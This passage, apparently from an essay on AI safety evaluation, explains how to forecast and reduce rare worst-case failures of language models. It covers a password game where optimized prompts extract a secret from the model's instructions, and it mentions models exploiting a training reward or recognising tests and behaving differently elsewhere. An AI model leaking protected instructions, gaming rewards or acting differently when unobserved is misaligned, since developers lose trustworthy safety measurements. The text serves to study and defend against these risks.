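For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast p is about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

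Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of these forecasts were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

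The overall risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, and both drew prompts from the same distribution. The simulations did not include users who start asking new kinds of questions or attackers who adapt to the model.

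### Why lower risk can still be hard to predict

Forecasts can fail even when the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

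One possible cause is a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum built a password game to study this. The model's instructions contain a password that it must never reveal, and each prompt tries to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts end in a string optimized to make the model leak the password. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test set contains none, a line fitted to its prompts is a poor guide to the worst case in deployment.

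Safety training doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Suppose the forecast chance of a leak on the worst prompt is 0.1%, and the true chance is 10%. If training divides both chances by 100, the model is much safer, but the forecast is still 100 times too low. To make the forecast accurate, training has to make the unusual prompts follow the same pattern as the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model directly on the forecast error. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A change in a prompt's score counts toward the update only if it would lower that prompt's risk.

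They compared this with direct risk minimization, which trains the model to lower its risk on the same tasks, and also tried calibration, which corrects the forecast without changing the model. A second experiment used a gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The table shows by what factor each method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks.

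| Method | Password game | With calibration | Gridworld | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | Below 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimization | Below 6 | Below 6 | 15 | 26 |
| Training on the forecast error | About 60 | About 75 | 14 | 52 |

In the password game, training on the forecast error made the worst case far more predictable than minimizing the risk directly did, although both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In the gridworld, the two methods did about equally well before calibration, presumably because reducing the risk in the rare layouts also brought it closer to the risk in the ordinary ones.

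A model can become more dangerous as it becomes more predictable. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the restriction on raising risk and used one fixed split of the prompts, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The sixtyfold improvement may matter less than it sounds, because the password game measures errors on a logarithmic scale. Predicting 10⁻⁴² when the truth is 10⁻⁴¹ counts as much as predicting 1% when the truth is 10%, although only the second error would affect a decision to release the model. Predictability matters most when the remaining risk is high enough that a developer needs to know its size.

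A gentler version of the training also improved forecasts on 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts while barely changing the model. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a large set of scored tasks for training.

### What developers can do about known failures

Developers can do more about a failure they already know about. They can collect examples from incident reports, have a red team write them, or generate them with another model. Even if the failure occurs only once in a million uses, they can add 1,000 examples to the training data and define them as a group. Group DRO then weights the group according to the model's loss on it, regardless of how often the failure occurs in real use. This solves the sampling problem and removes CVaR's limit on the examples' weight.

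In the password game, the training data included the optimized attacks, and direct risk minimization almost eliminated leaks in response to similar attacks on new passwords. In a separate test with 4-billion-parameter models and a harder version of the game, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled responses. The models trained by direct risk minimization and on the forecast error did not leak it in any sampled response. Since direct risk minimization has no worst-case objective, most of the improvement probably came from the training examples, as it often did when researchers compared group DRO with simple balancing.

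New examples help only if the model learns something general from them. A large network can memorize a small group of attacks, just as it can memorize 56 images of waterbirds on land, and an attacker can switch to a method that the group doesn't cover. An objective that keeps focusing training on the worst known group may even leave fewer resources for finding other groups.

Training that makes a failure rarer without eliminating it is still valuable. If training reduces the failure rate from one in a million uses to one in ten million, a system with a billion uses a day has 100 failures a day instead of 1,000. This is a large benefit if each failure harms a few people. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the benefit depends on the number of uses. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to about 10%. Over a hundred million uses, it is nearly 100% at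 either rate.

### Evidence at catastrophic rates

The most direct evidence of a very low failure rate would be a very large test without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million independent uses, and ruling out one above one in a billion would take about 3 billion. The test inputs would also have to match those the system receives after release, and the test would have to detect every failure.

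Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a language model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a harmful response 20% of the time and the original does so 0.01% of the time, each harmful sample counts on average as 1/2,000 of a failure. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful response.

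Such an estimate can still miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version doesn't produce. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. This is a serious concern for an agent that can act on real systems.

A convincing experiment would train copies of the same model with equal compute on either the average reward, balanced data, or a tail objective. It would estimate failure rates near one in a million with a method that agrees with ordinary sampling when failures are more common. The check for failures should differ from the training reward, so that a model can't pass by exploiting that reward. The test should also include kinds of failure withheld from training and measure whether the safer model is still useful. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, but it includes no model trained on CVaR and can't measure failure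 rates near one in a million.

A model could still recognize tests and behave differently elsewhere, so developers would also need records from actual use, including failures that users or outside investigators found. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest estimated probability of harm while a system is in use, which could show rising risk before a failure occurs.
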